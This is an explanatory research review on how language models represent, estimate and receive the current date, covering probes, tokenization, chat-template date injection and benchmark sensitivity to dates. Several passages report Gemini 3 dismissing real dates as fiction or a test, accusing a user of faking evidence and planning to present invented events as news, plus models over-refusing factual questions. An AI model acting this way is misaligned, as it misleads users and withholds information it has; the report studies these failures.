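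A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but the model may not use it, and it may come from a simpler source than the researchers assumed. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked the same study's location probes by measuring how well the spelling of a place name predicts where it is. For places in the United States and the world, spelling alone accounted for half to two thirds of the original score. The probes still captured most of the remaining variation, so these models had learned more than spelling patterns. For places within New York City, the scores were too low to tell whether they had. Date probes could have the same problem, since a person's name can be a clue to when they lived.

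Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that dates can be read from even very simple models. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based only on how often it appears near other words. Years that are close together tend to appear together in text, and this is enough to arrange them along a curve from which a linear probe can recover the year. A timeline that a probe recovers from a large model may therefore reflect nothing more sophisticated than these word statistics.

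None of these probes tested for a representation of the current year. A model can represent that Napoleon lived before Churchill without representing whether it is now 2023 or 2026.

### Weekdays and months form circles

The calendar repeats, so a straight line suits it badly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange weekdays and months in circles, in calendar order. If Monday is day 0, the position of day d is approximately

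(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

Karkada and colleagues also trace such circles to word statistics. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the researchers proved that this regularity produces a circle. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the seasons. Van Adrichem and colleagues see a similarity with the associative year, another pattern from pre-training that is hard to change.

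To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activations for the named day to another day's place on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of that token's activations at the layer. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, so having the representation doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

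Models do not necessarily calculate by moving around the circle. Llama 3.1 8B uses the circle to represent the month in a question, but it calculates with ordinary numbers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that it works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they transferred activations from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February.

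Researchers disagree about whether the weekday circle represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues concluded that it does, after observing that "very early on Monday" falls slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by a similar amount. Pushing the activations around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, whereas pushing them in a different direction changed it by one or two hours. The shift is real, but the later tests suggest that the model represents the hour outside the circle.

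### Periods of text and facts tied to a year

Developers can also change a model's weights to suit a period. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) trained a model further on text from a single month or year, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones. Adding this difference, which they call a time vector, to the original weights improves the model's performance on text from that period. Blending the vectors for two periods also improved performance on text from the time between them, without further training. These results show that the model fits a period's text better, but do not show that it treats that period as the present.

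In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations as it wrote to push it towards Old, Middle or Early Modern English or Chinese. When asked how to live a good life, the model set to Early Modern English began "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". With the best method for the Qwen2.5-14B base model, an average of 26% of the people and things in its answers still came from after the target period. For the oldest periods, removing the archaic style from the adjustment produced more of these anachronisms, so style and knowledge seem to be linked. The method works with periods that last for centuries, so it is of little use to a developer who wants to move a model from 2023 to 2026.

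Some facts are true only for a particular year, such as who led a country in 2009. In *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), Park, Yoon and colleagues looked for the components that models use to recall such facts. They found a few attention heads (parts of a layer that pass information between tokens) that were active for facts tied to a year but not for timeless facts. The two main ones in Llama 2 were in layers 15 and 18. Disabling these heads made the model worse at recalling the right fact for a given year. The prompts in this kind of task supply the year, so the heads help explain how a model uses a year it is given, but not which year it assumes when the prompt doesn't include one.

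### How dates split into tokens

A model may not receive a date as a single unit. OLMo 2 reads "2002" as "200" and "2", while the original OLMo splits a year into pairs of digits, such as "20" and "25". *Date Fragments* (2025) introduced a score for how badly such splits break up a date. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts it to several languages and writes it as

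F = α₁ × split + α₂ × delimiter + α₃ × ΔN + α₄ × θ

The first term is 1 if the split breaks a unit such as the year, and the second is 1 if it loses a separator such as a hyphen; otherwise, each is 0. ΔN is the number of extra tokens, and θ measures how far the pieces differ from an ideal division into day, month and year. The α values weight the terms according to people's judgments of how severe different splits are. A tokenizer that splits "2025-03-14" into "202", "5", "-", "03", "-" and "14" breaks the year, keeps both hyphens and uses one token more than the ideal five.

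Splitting numbers into single digits can help a model with arithmetic, but the model then has to combine several tokens to represent a year. On the tense prompt, OLMo 2 can place a year in the past from "199" alone, but "202" could begin a year on either side of the 2023 cutoff, so the model needs the last digit to choose a verb. Knocking out layers at that digit had a larger effect for future years than for past ones.

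### Whether the difference matters in use

In the visa example, an assistant had to count the days until a deadline. If it calculates from the date in the prompt, an outdated associative year may not affect the count, but it could still affect the tense of the assistant's writing. Suppose a model with a 2023 cutoff has the correct date, October 2026, in its system prompt, and a user asks it to describe a trade fair from June 2025. The model might state today's date correctly and still write that the fair "will take place".

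It is unknown how often this happens. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the next word after a very short prompt, whereas in a full reply the user's question and the model's earlier sentences provide many more clues about tense. They cite one case from everyday use, in which Willison asked an image model for the main events of December 2024. The model replied that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. Such a mistake can keep a model from giving information it has, but a single reply can't show which notion of the current year caused it.

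A more direct test would give a model the correct date, ask it to write about events between its cutoff and that date, and count the verbs in the wrong tense. Until someone runs it, developers who add a date to a prompt should check more than the answer to "What year is it?", because a model can answer correctly and still use verb tenses that fit the old year.

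## How a model estimates today's date when it is not told

When a developer leaves the date out of the prompt, a model can still make a reasonable estimate by counting forward from its training cutoff to allow for the delay before release and the time it has been in use, then adjusting for any clues in the conversation. But models often answer as though their training data ended today, and some have rejected the correct date when a user gave it.

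### Counting forward from the cutoff

If people use a model evenly throughout its service, the average question arrives halfway through. This gives a simple formula:

expected date = cutoff + delay before release + ½ × period of service

Take Claude Sonnet 4's dates, and suppose that people use the model evenly for exactly one year.

| Step | Days added | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable knowledge ends | None | January 31, 2025 |
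| Delay before release | 111 | May 22, 2025 |
| Half of one year's service | 182 | November 20, 2025 |

The average date of use is almost ten months after the cutoff. Of the 365 days of service, 141 fall in 2026, so there is about a 39% chance that a question comes from that year. If a user asks what year it is, the best single answer is 2025, but the model should add that it could well be 2026.

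A model can't do this calculation exactly, because its training text contains neither its release date nor its retirement date. It has to estimate them from what was usual for earlier models. Pęzik and colleagues list release dates and developers' cutoffs for 22 models with a single published cutoff. The delay between the two ranges from about one to 14 months, with a median of seven to eight, so Claude Sonnet 4 came out unusually soon after its cutoff. For a model with the same cutoff, a typical delay would put its release in mid-September 2025 and its average date of use in March 2026. About 70% of its use would then fall in 2026, so 2026 would be the better guess.

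How long a model stays in use is just as uncertain. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but people who have downloaded an open model can run it for as long as they like. A few copies that stay in use for years move the average date of use later.

### Using clues in the conversation

Clues can change the estimate considerably. Suppose that a user asks for help with "my 2025 tax return", and that people are ten times as likely to write this in 2026 as in 2025. (The factor of ten is invented.) The odds of 2026 change as follows:

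new odds = old odds × (probability of the clue in 2026 / probability of the clue in 2025)

The old odds of 2026 are 39 to 61, or about 0.64. Multiplying by ten gives 6.4, so a single phrase raises the probability of 2026 from 39% to about 86%.

Some clues set an earliest possible date. If a news report in the conversation is dated February 10, 2026, today is that date or later, unless the report is fake or fictional. Unfamiliar names of products or officeholders are weaker evidence that time has passed. A model should expect to see such names, because most conversations take place months after its training data ends.

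### Starting from the wrong cutoff

The calculation also depends on the model using the correct cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, nine months before the cutoff Anthropic publishes. If it added the same 293 days to the end of that month, its estimate would be February 17, 2025, three months before its public release. If it added nothing, its estimate would be almost 19 months before the midpoint of its time in service.

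GPT-OSS-120B's error is much larger. It gives September 2021 as its cutoff, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. Adding a typical delay between cutoff and release, plus half a year of use, would bring its estimate only to November 2022.

The models that misstated their cutoffs all gave a date that was too early, so their errors don't cancel out. The training text may include little about the last months before a cutoff, so a model that judges its cutoff by how much it can recall about each month should choose a somewhat later date than that method gives before counting forward to estimate today's date.

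### What models answer when asked

Post-trained OLMo 2 models do not seem to count forward from the end of their training data. When Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two of them for the current year without giving them a date, both answered 2023. Their training data runs to December 2023, so this answer was wrong for practically anyone who could have used the finished models.

OLMo2-7B, the larger of the two, gave its answer an average probability of only 52.5%, but that answer was still a year in which the model was not yet available.

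These models are small, and they only had to give a year. The result doesn't show how a large commercial assistant would respond if a user explained that time had passed since its training and asked for its best guess.

### Older answers and the current date

Models can also fall behind their own cutoffs when they answer questions about facts. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues studied this in *Set the Clock* (2024) using Llama 2, a Meta model whose pre-training data ended in September 2022. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The questions did not mention a year. Llama 2's answers matched the correct answers for 2019 better than those for any later year.

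The researchers then tried to make the model answer as of 2022. One method added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five examples. Another fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and left the date out of the prompt. A third fine-tuned it on the newest answer it already seemed to know for each question, which could be from an earlier year. The scores below measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. The last column shows each answer's best score against the correct answers for every year.

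| Llama 2 70B | Score for 2022 | Best score for any year |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Year and examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the newest known answers | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning on 2022 answers raised the score for 2022 by 62% but left the best score for any year almost unchanged. This suggests that the model had already learned many of the newer answers and that fine-tuning made it give them more often. Two other results support this explanation. The gains were no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions, and fine-tuning on answers from random years did not move the model towards recent ones.

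Prompting worked almost as well as fine-tuning, so a user can remove much of the lag by saying which year they mean. But neither method made the model equally good at every year. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on answers from each of six years, it did best on 2019, probably because people had not yet written as much about 2022.

Training a model to answer as of 2022 does not give it the right date. If someone had asked Llama 2 in 2024 who held a certain office, the best response would have been the newest name it knew, with a warning that the information was about two years old. The model needs its cutoff to choose the name and an estimate of today's date to decide whether a warning is needed. Training it to treat 2022 as the present could help it choose the name but make it less likely to give the warning.

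### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an argument with Google's Gemini 3 about the date. He was testing the model a day before its release on November 18, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). In a post on X, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he wrote that the model would not accept that it was 2025 and "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

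Karpathy showed the model news articles, Wikipedia entries and image search results from 2025. The model replied that he had faked them with generative AI, and cited tiny details in the image thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024. Counting forward from there makes 2025 the earliest plausible year, so Karpathy was telling the model something it should already have expected.

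A bad starting estimate of the year can survive good evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model assigns a 0.1% chance that it is 2025 and a 5% chance that it is 2024 and the user is faking evidence. The user then shows it a convincing article from 2025. Anyone could find such an article in 2025, but perhaps only one faker in five could produce one in 2024. After seeing the article, the model should still consider faking ten times as likely as the year being 2025, because one fifth of 5% is 1%, compared with 0.1%.

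- The year is 2025: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
- The article is a fake: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

A fake article is still ten times as likely as the year really being 2025. More articles from the same user hardly help, since someone who can fake one can probably fake several. If the model had started with a 95% chance of 2025 and the same 5% chance of a faker, 2025 would have been 95 times as likely as a fake. Search results can settle the question because they come from a tool that the user can't easily control.

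This was one conversation with an unreleased model. Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, the model may have relied on it over the date the user gave, which is a different fault from estimating the date badly. Other reports are harder to explain this way.

### True dates treated as fiction or a test

Gemini 3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read a summary of it. Alice Blair asked the model to edit an issue of her newsletter about recent events in AI. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, she reports that the model treated her nonfiction in its reasoning as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The system prompt gave the correct date, November 18, 2025, but the model thought this date was in the future. It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had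 already released, as invented. None of this appeared in the edits it returned.

The problem was still there in February 2026, three months later, when the blogger jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the search results as "alternate reality or satire". For another question, it concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and treated the correct date in its prompt as further evidence of a test. So neither including the date in the prompt nor web search reliably solved the problem.

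An earlier Google model made a similar mistake. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that the model attributed dates from 2025 to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user challenged it, the model apologized, then described April 3, 2025 as "only about a year from now".

Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 too heavily on test-like tasks, which made it too likely to conclude that it was being tested. A reader commenting on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. These attacks often include strange claims about the model's situation, so a model trained to discount such claims might also discount a surprising date. Neither person gave experimental evidence. The reports come from people who noticed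 odd behavior and wrote about it, so they can't show how often the problem occurs.

A date a year after a model's cutoff is normal in ordinary use, so a model that treats it as a sign of a test will flag a large share of its real conversations as possible tests. A date in the distant future can be good evidence of a test. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, gave models system prompts with years as late as 2223.

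According to jefftk, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, although it first spent a lot of time and text on imaginary scenarios. The risk of a misleading answer is greater when the model has to fill gaps. When it was asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini reasoned that the user wanted a forecast presented as current news. A model that follows this plan could present invented events as real, and a user who reads only the answer would have no warning.

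### Guessing too early and refusing to guess

A model that answers as if no time has passed since its training presents old information as current. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died. It might reply that he "is still alive as of 2025", though he died on March 21 of that year. The reply applies information from the training data to a period the data may not cover.

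A model can also make the opposite mistake and refuse to give any estimate. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked post-trained OLMo 2 models about recurring facts, such as the latest Nobel laureates. The models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 25%. Caution makes sense for some of these questions, but a user who asks for the most recent laureate the model knows of has already accepted that the answer may be out of date. Likewise, "I can't know today's date" is true but doesn't answer a request for a best guess. A model with Claude Sonnet 4's dates could say that it is probably late 2025 or early 2026 and that the user's device will show the exact date.

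How much an estimate helps depends on how precise the answer must be. In the visa example, the estimate of November 20, 2025 gives 222 days. This is much closer to the true 119 than a count from March 2025, but it could still lead the client to overstay. For a deadline, the model should ask for the date or explain how to count the days. An estimate that is off by a few months is good enough for judging whether the model's knowledge of a fast-moving subject is likely to be out of date.

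Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 covers only the easier case, in which the software supplies the date. When a developer using the API leaves the date out, the model needs to have learned in training that time passes after the cutoff. Another reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposed a training document that would tell a model to expect its knowledge to fall months behind and search results to surprise it, as they would someone who had spent those months in a cave. Unlike a specific date learned in training, this advice would stay correct for as long as people used the model.

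## How the current date is put into the prompt

A model that receives the correct date doesn't have to estimate it. Usually a program adds the date to the prompt, and an error in that program can give the model the wrong date or none.

### From the clock to the tokens

Suppose that a request reaches a server at 2 a.m. on March 4, 2026, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time. The date then enters the prompt as follows:

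1. The software reads the server's clock, which typically counts the seconds since the start of 1970.
2. It converts the count to a calendar date in some time zone. The date is March 4 in UTC, but in Los Angeles it is still 6 p.m. on March 3.
3. It writes the date in a fixed format, such as "04 Mar 2026".
4. A chat template or the provider's server software inserts this text into the prompt.
5. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens.

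The model receives only the tokens. They don't show which time zone the software used, or whether the date came from a clock at all. With Meta's Llama 3.2, the visa firm's prompt would begin like this:

> Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023
>
> Today Date: 04 Mar 2026
>
> You are an assistant for a firm that handles visa applications. Answer briefly.

The firm wrote only the last line.

### The templates of six open models

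*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) describes how the templates of six open models add the date. Each template also prints a fixed knowledge cutoff just before the date. The table shows what each template would print on July 14, 2026.

| Model | Cutoff in the template | Date in the template | When the date appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | December 2023 | 26 Jul 2024 | Always, unless the caller supplies another date |
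| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | December 2023 | 14 Jul 2026 | Always |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | June 2024 | 2026-07-14 | Always |
| SmolLM3 3B (Hugging Face) | June 2025 | 14 July 2026 | Unless the system prompt contains "/system_override" |
| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | April 2024 | July 14, 2026 | Only if the caller supplies no system prompt |
| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral) | October 1, 2023 | 2026-07-14 | Only if the caller supplies no system prompt |

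The tokenizers also split these dates differently. For Llama, GPT-OSS and SmolLM3, the day and month take one token each and the year takes two. Mistral's tokenizer splits the whole date into single digits, and Granite's does the same with the day and year.

Llama 3.1 is the only one of the six whose template doesn't get the date from the system clock. An example prompt in Meta's documentation has the date July 23, 2024, while the template contains July 26. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, yuchenlin compared two versions of the template and found that an update had added both the cutoff and the date to every prompt.

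*Dating the Model* describes Llama 3.1 as inserting the current date automatically, but Zahran and colleagues found that this happens only when the software running the model passes a date to the template. A Meta employee's comment on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, supports their finding. In the thread *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, rstaruch asked whether Llama 3.2 was meant to add the date lines. The employee replied that it was, and that Llama 3.2, unlike 3.1, uses the current date unless the developer overrides it.

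Developers can override the built-in date by setting the template's date_string parameter, which replaces it. This is cleaner than the employee's example, which put a different date in the developer's system prompt. With that approach, the model would receive two dates, because the template prints its date above whatever the developer writes.

### Dates added on the provider's servers

Outsiders usually can't inspect a closed model's template, so they must infer from its replies whether it receives the date. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) describes sending GPT-5 the words "current date" through OpenAI's API on August 15, 2025. The model replied "2025-08-15". When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French. OpenAI was therefore supplying the date in text that a developer's system prompt did not replace.

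The exact wording of that text is less certain. Willison quotes a version that someone else extracted from the model, but he couldn't confirm it. *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a similar version that also gives a knowledge cutoff of October 2024. OpenAI's published cutoff is September, but GPT-5 gave October 2024 when Qian and colleagues tested it. If the quoted line is real, the model may have been repeating its prompt.

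*Dating the Model* found that GPT-5.1 also gave the correct date when the researchers left the system prompt empty. The paper also shows that a company hosting an open model can add a date that the model's template lacks. Qwen3's default template has no date, but the model correctly gave July 10, 2026 when the researchers called it without a system prompt, tools or internet access through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Someone who reads only the published template can't tell whether a hosted copy receives the date.

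A hidden date can conflict with one that the developer supplies. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer describes testing a scheduling program that had to treat February 6, 2026 as the present on every run. The developer put this date in the system prompt and asked four models what day it was. GPT-5 mini gave the actual date, February 12, and its answer stated that OpenAI's system message took priority over the developer's instruction. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models gave February 6. GPT-5.2's answer mentioned no conflict, so the model may have received no second date or may have followed the developer's date without mentioning the other. The test was small and informal, but it shows that a developer can't always replace the provider's date by supplying another.

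### The chat product and the API

Anthropic includes the current date in prompts in its own apps but generally leaves developers who use its API to add it themselves. OpenAI has supplied a date through its API even to developers who didn't want one.

Anthropic has also changed where the date appears. Claude Sonnet 4's prompt gave it in the second line. The November 9 version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a placeholder, "currentDateTime", near the end, in the paragraph about the model's cutoff. The name suggests the software may fill in the time as well as the date, but the published text doesn't show the result. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Cowork, its tool for office work.

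ChatGPT seems to receive a date too. *GPT-5 System Prompt* reproduces what it presents as ChatGPT's system prompt from August 7, 2025, which includes the current date and a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. OpenAI has not confirmed this text either. If both extracted versions are accurate, the ChatGPT prompt gave GPT-5 a cutoff date four months earlier than the API prompt did, perhaps because ChatGPT and the API used different models under the same name.

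### Why providers add the date

People often refer to time in ways that make sense only if the listener knows today's date. If a client writes on March 3, 2026 that an interview is "next Friday", the model needs the date to work out that this means March 6 or, as some people use the phrase, March 13. It also needs the day of the week, which none of the six templates prints. The model has to calculate it, for example by starting from a day it knows:

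- January 1, 2026 was a Thursday.
- March 3 is 61 days later, which is eight weeks and five days.
- Five days after a Thursday is a Tuesday.

A developer can spare the model this calculation by including the weekday in the date string.

The date also helps a model decide when to search the web. A question about the current prime minister needs a search if the model's knowledge is a year old, but may not if it is a week old. When the model does search, the date lets it turn "this year's tax rates" into a query that names the year. Meta may have added the date with search in mind, because a user in rstaruch's discussion traced the date in the larger Llama 3.1 model to an update about tool use. This is a guess, since the update did not mention the date.

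If the model can't search the web, it can still warn the user. Claude Opus 5's prompt gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff. For questions about current officeholders, the prompt tells the model to give the latest information it has, note that this may be outdated, and suggest turning on web search. With the current date, the model can also tell the user how old its information is, which on November 9, 2026 would be more than five months.

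Some developers don't want the date in the prompt. The complaint *TO OPENAI* asks for a way to turn off the hidden text entirely. It says the cutoff line makes GPT-5 refuse to use newer information that a developer has supplied through retrieval, but gives no example. Researchers also have reason to object, because a changing date can affect their test results.

### Missing and frozen dates

As documented, the Granite and Mistral templates can drop the date without warning. For example, if the visa firm ran its assistant on Granite without supplying a system prompt, the model would receive the date. If the firm then added "Answer briefly" as a system prompt, that prompt would replace the default one, which contains the date.

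In rstaruch's discussion, a user of Llama 3.2 reported in November that the template still printed July 26, 2024 as the current date. A likely cause is an outdated version of Transformers, a widely used library for running open models. Llama 3.2's template gets the date from a function that older versions of Transformers lack, and it falls back on the July date when the function is missing. Zahran and colleagues found that the code for one published paper used one of these older versions, and that prompts saved by a public leaderboard on September 27, 2024 also contained the July date.

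A frozen date can be worse than no date for a user with a deadline, because the model has no reason to ask for the right one. If the visa client asked on March 3, 2026 how many days remained until June 30, a model that relied on the frozen date would answer 704 instead of 119.

A wrong clock could cause an even larger error. If a computer's count of seconds is reset to zero, it gives the date as January 1, 1970. Zahran and colleagues tested this date and January 1, 2000 because a misconfigured clock could produce them, but they don't report finding either in a real system.

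### Midnight and time zones

The date in the prompt can become outdated when a conversation continues past midnight, because some software sets the date when the conversation begins and never changes it. If a user returns to such a conversation two weeks later, the date in the prompt will be two weeks old. Anthropic says that its apps use the system prompt at the start of every conversation, but it does not say whether they update the date in later messages.

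Other software rebuilds the whole prompt for each new message, so the date stays current but earlier messages can change meaning. Suppose a client writes at 11:55 p.m. on March 3 that an appointment is "tomorrow", then sends another message ten minutes later. The date at the top now reads March 4. Unless the messages have timestamps, nothing in the prompt shows that the client wrote "tomorrow" on March 3, and the model may place the appointment on March 5 instead of March 4. Both problems follow from the design, but this report has no documented case of either.

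Time zones can cause errors even in a short session. If a server uses UTC, its date differs from the user's for part of every day:

hours per day with the wrong date = difference between local time and UTC, in hours

| City, in early March | Difference from UTC | Hours when the UTC date is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| London | 0 | None |
| Los Angeles | 8 hours behind | 4 p.m. to midnight |
| Tokyo | 9 hours ahead | Midnight to 9 a.m. |

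In Los Angeles, the UTC date is a day ahead for a third of the day, including the whole evening. A user there who asks on the evening of March 3 for a reminder "tomorrow" could get one for March 5. *TO OPENAI* says the hidden date is wrong for customers in other places and breaks scheduling programs, but doesn't describe a particular case. The time difference makes such errors almost certain wherever the software uses UTC and the model isn't given the user's local time.

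### Dates and cached prompts

Providers often use prompt caching, which saves the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. This makes requests faster and cheaper. The provider can't reuse anything from the first differing token onward, so a date near the top prevents reuse of almost the entire prompt when the day changes. *TO OPENAI* predicts that the hidden date would do this to every developer's cache at midnight UTC. The prediction follows from the design, but no measurement supports it.

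A more precise time has a much larger effect on caching. In *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API*, a developer describes a system prompt that ended with the date, with about 40% of the input coming from the cache. An update added the time to the second so that the model could greet users appropriately. This made the system prompt different in every request, and the cached share fell to zero. The developer fixed this by replacing the time with a word such as "Evening", which changes only a few times a day.

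A provider's prompt cache can't give the model an old date, because a prompt with a new date no longer matches the saved one. An application can still send an old date if it saves its system prompt with the date filled in and reuses it on later days.

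## What changes when only the date changes

Two studies from 2026 gave models tasks unrelated to time and changed only the date in the prompt. In both, changing the date altered some answers, but no recent date made models reliably worse. The effect looks several times larger in one study than in the other because they measure it differently.

### Nine models on every date of 2024

In *Dating the Model*, Mario Sanz-Guerrero and three colleagues tested nine open models with every date from January 1 to December 31, 2024. Every system prompt contained the words "Current date" and a date, even for models whose own templates don't add one. They had a language model check the questions, and it found none whose answer depended on the time.

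On the three multiple-choice tests, the researchers took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability, with no random sampling and no written explanation. On the other tests, the model wrote full answers. The table gives the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst dates, in percentage points.

| Test | Content | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
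| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 3.80 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.46 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 7.75 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 4.81 | 7.32 |

Across the three multiple-choice tests, the average gap is 2.5 points. Rankings also changed on MMLU, where Qwen3-Next came first and GPT-OSS 120B second with June 26, 2024 in the prompt. With June 27, they swapped places, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third. The two leaders were only 0.7 points apart when the prompt contained no date, so a few changed answers were enough to reverse their order.

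Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for dates that generally raised or lowered scores and found none. For a given date, a model's scores on two multiple-choice tests fell on the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. The figure was also 51% for two different models on the same test. Scores didn't drift in a common direction over the year, and every score without a date fell within the range of scores with one.

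The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was unsure about. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 84% when the choice stayed the same all year, and 42% when it didn't. If two letters are almost tied, a slight change in the prompt can change which one is ahead.

The math results are harder to interpret, because some of the 7.75-point gap on GSM8K could be the ordinary randomness of written answers. For these answers, the models chose words partly at random, at their default settings. The researchers fixed the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, so the same prompt always produced the same text. But changing the date shifts the probabilities slightly, and one different word early on can change the rest of the answer, much as a new seed would. The study doesn't report how much scores vary between seeds on a single date.

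The same problem affects a follow-up test in which Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering MMLU questions. The model's scores varied more between dates than when it answered directly. Putting five worked examples in the prompt reduced the average multiple-choice gap only from 2.5 to 2.3 points.

### Counting the answers that flip

Zahran and colleagues removed the randomness by making their models always choose the most probable next token. They tested the six models whose templates they had examined on questions from GSM8K, HumanEval, four MMLU subjects and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. Each model answered 96 questions per test under nine dates: a baseline in mid-2026 and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026. Repeating the baseline reproduced every answer exactly, so any changes in the answers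 under other dates were due to the date.

Their main measure is churn, the share of questions that switch between correct and incorrect when one condition changes:

churn = (right to wrong + wrong to right) / number of questions

change in accuracy = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / number of questions

Suppose a new date makes four right answers out of 100 wrong and three wrong ones right. Churn is then 7%, but accuracy falls by only one point. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) also measures churn, between successive versions of a prompt, because gains and losses can leave the overall score almost unchanged.

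Between two dates in 2024–2026, the median churn across the 24 combinations of model and test was 6.6%, while accuracy changed by a median of 2.3 points. Moving the date by one day flipped a median of 4.3% of answers. The table gives each model's average over the four tests and the churn from reducing the batch size (the number of requests processed together) from 32 to 8.

| Model | Churn, two random dates | Churn, one day apart | Churn, batch size | Answers with different text, two random dates |
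|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 81% |

Some answers flip because the model makes a simple reasoning error. One question asked for the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. With February 12, 2025 in the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B correctly found that x = 1 works. With February 10, it calculated 1 + 1 = 2, did not reduce this to 0, and answered that there were no zeros.

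The wording changes far more often than the score (last column). To see whether the changes matter to a reader, Zahran and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each model's IFEval answers under two dates, without telling it which date each answer came from. Where the answers differed, GPT-5.4 judged one better in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some safety test results also changed with the date.

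These results don't show that any particular date makes the models perform worse. The eight random dates gave 192 comparisons with the baseline, of which up to about ten could look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. Only two did, and one of those was an improvement. The researchers also ranked all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 by how much they changed each model's output and tested the top six. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no loss was statistically significant.

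With 96 questions per test, though, the study could easily miss a loss of a few points. The largest loss was 12.5 points, for GPT-OSS-20B on IFEval when the date was set to February 2, 2024, one of the dates that changed the output most. The model failed to reach a final answer on 42 questions with that date, compared with 28 in the baseline.

### Why the gap over a year looks so large

The 7.75-point gap is between the best and worst of 366 dates, while 2.3 points is the average change between two dates picked at random. Testing more dates gives more chances of an unusually good or bad score, so the gap between the best and worst tends to widen even if no date has any lasting advantage.

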